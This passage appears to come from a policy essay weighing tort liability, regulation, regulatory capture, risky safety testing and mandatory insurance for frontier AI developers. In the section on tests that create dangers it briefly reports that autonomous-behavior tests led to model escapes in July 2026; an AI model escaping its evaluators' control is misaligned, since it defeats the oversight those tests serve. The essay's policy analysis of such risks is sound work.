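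Ball objects that relying on lawsuits would leave judges and juries to set technical standards for a general-purpose technology, one case at a time and after the fact. That is a fair description of tort law. Courts rely on expert witnesses in medical and engineering cases, but Ramakrishnan notes that independent experts on frontier models are scarce. Even academics have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction would reduce the need for experts, though mainly in cases where anyone can see that the model went wrong.

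Ball does not object to learning about the risks. In 2025, he and Ramakrishnan wrote that experts disagree about how to identify and measure the risks of frontier AI, when they will arise and what to do about them. They concluded that regulation's main task, at least for now, is arguably to help policymakers and the public understand those risks. At a minimum, they thought, regulation might require companies to disclose their riskiest activities and any especially dangerous capabilities that emerge. Their argument supports a duty to produce information, but it is also a reason to delay detailed safety standards until people know what the standards should contain.

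### Capture

A large developer may welcome rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic sells models and would help shape any law it proposed. But we can't judge whether a test is useful from a company's motives, and a duty that applied only to the largest developers would bind Anthropic while exempting most of its potential competitors.

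Regulatory capture becomes a greater danger once officials start writing the details. They will need technical advice, and most of the people who can give it work for the developers or used to. Publishing the proposed tests and letting outside researchers suggest others would make it harder for companies to steer the rules toward tests they already pass. Lawsuits are a useful backstop because juries, unlike regulators, have no continuing relationship with the developer.

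### Tests that create dangers

To find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, testers must try hard to get that help. If they succeed, the transcript may itself be dangerous. Tests of autonomous behavior can lead to escapes, as they did in July 2026. A legal duty would mean more of this testing, and a rule that companies keep records for six years would leave hazardous material on their computers, where it could be stolen.

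But skipping the test does not remove the ability from the model, and a criminal may discover it anyway. A better reply would be to have government laboratories that already handle weapons secrets run the most dangerous evaluations, much as Cantwell suggests, and publish only their conclusions. The public would then have to trust findings it could not check. A court could let a plaintiff's expert read the records in a secure room, but the case would be slower and more expensive.

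### Harms too large to pay for, and insurance

Liability is a weak deterrent against harms that would bankrupt any developer, and Ramakrishnan adds that it could make a developer more reckless. A company that has caused such a harm but has not yet lost in court may "gamble for resurrection" by rushing out a risky model that could earn enough to save it. If the gamble fails, the company is no worse off, because it was going bankrupt anyway. A regulator that can stop the release protects against this much better than another lawsuit would.

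Some people hope that insurers could do the regulator's job. If a legislature required every frontier developer to buy liability insurance, insurers would have a financial reason to find out which developers were careful. In the nineteenth century, steam boiler insurers sent inspectors to look for weak boilers before they exploded. Mandatory insurance would also guarantee victims some money if the developer fails, and the government would not have to choose the tests.

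Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn why. No insurer has comparable experience of an AI catastrophe, so it would have to guess at the premium or exclude the risk. Insurance is also most useful for losses the insurer can afford. American nuclear operators must carry $500 million of insurance for each site, and would share the cost of a larger accident through a pool that brings the total to roughly $16 billion. That is less than a tenth of the $200 billion catastrophe in Ramakrishnan's example. He cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who draw on experience with cybersecurity to argue that liability and insurance are limited in how well they can regulate AI safety.

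Insurance could work better for smaller, more frequent harms, such as data loss caused by AI agents, because insurers would soon have claims to study. A statute would have to let insurers see a developer's test results and require them to share what they learned about accidents. Otherwise each insurer would see only its own customers' losses, and a developer with worrying results could look for an insurer that asked fewer questions.
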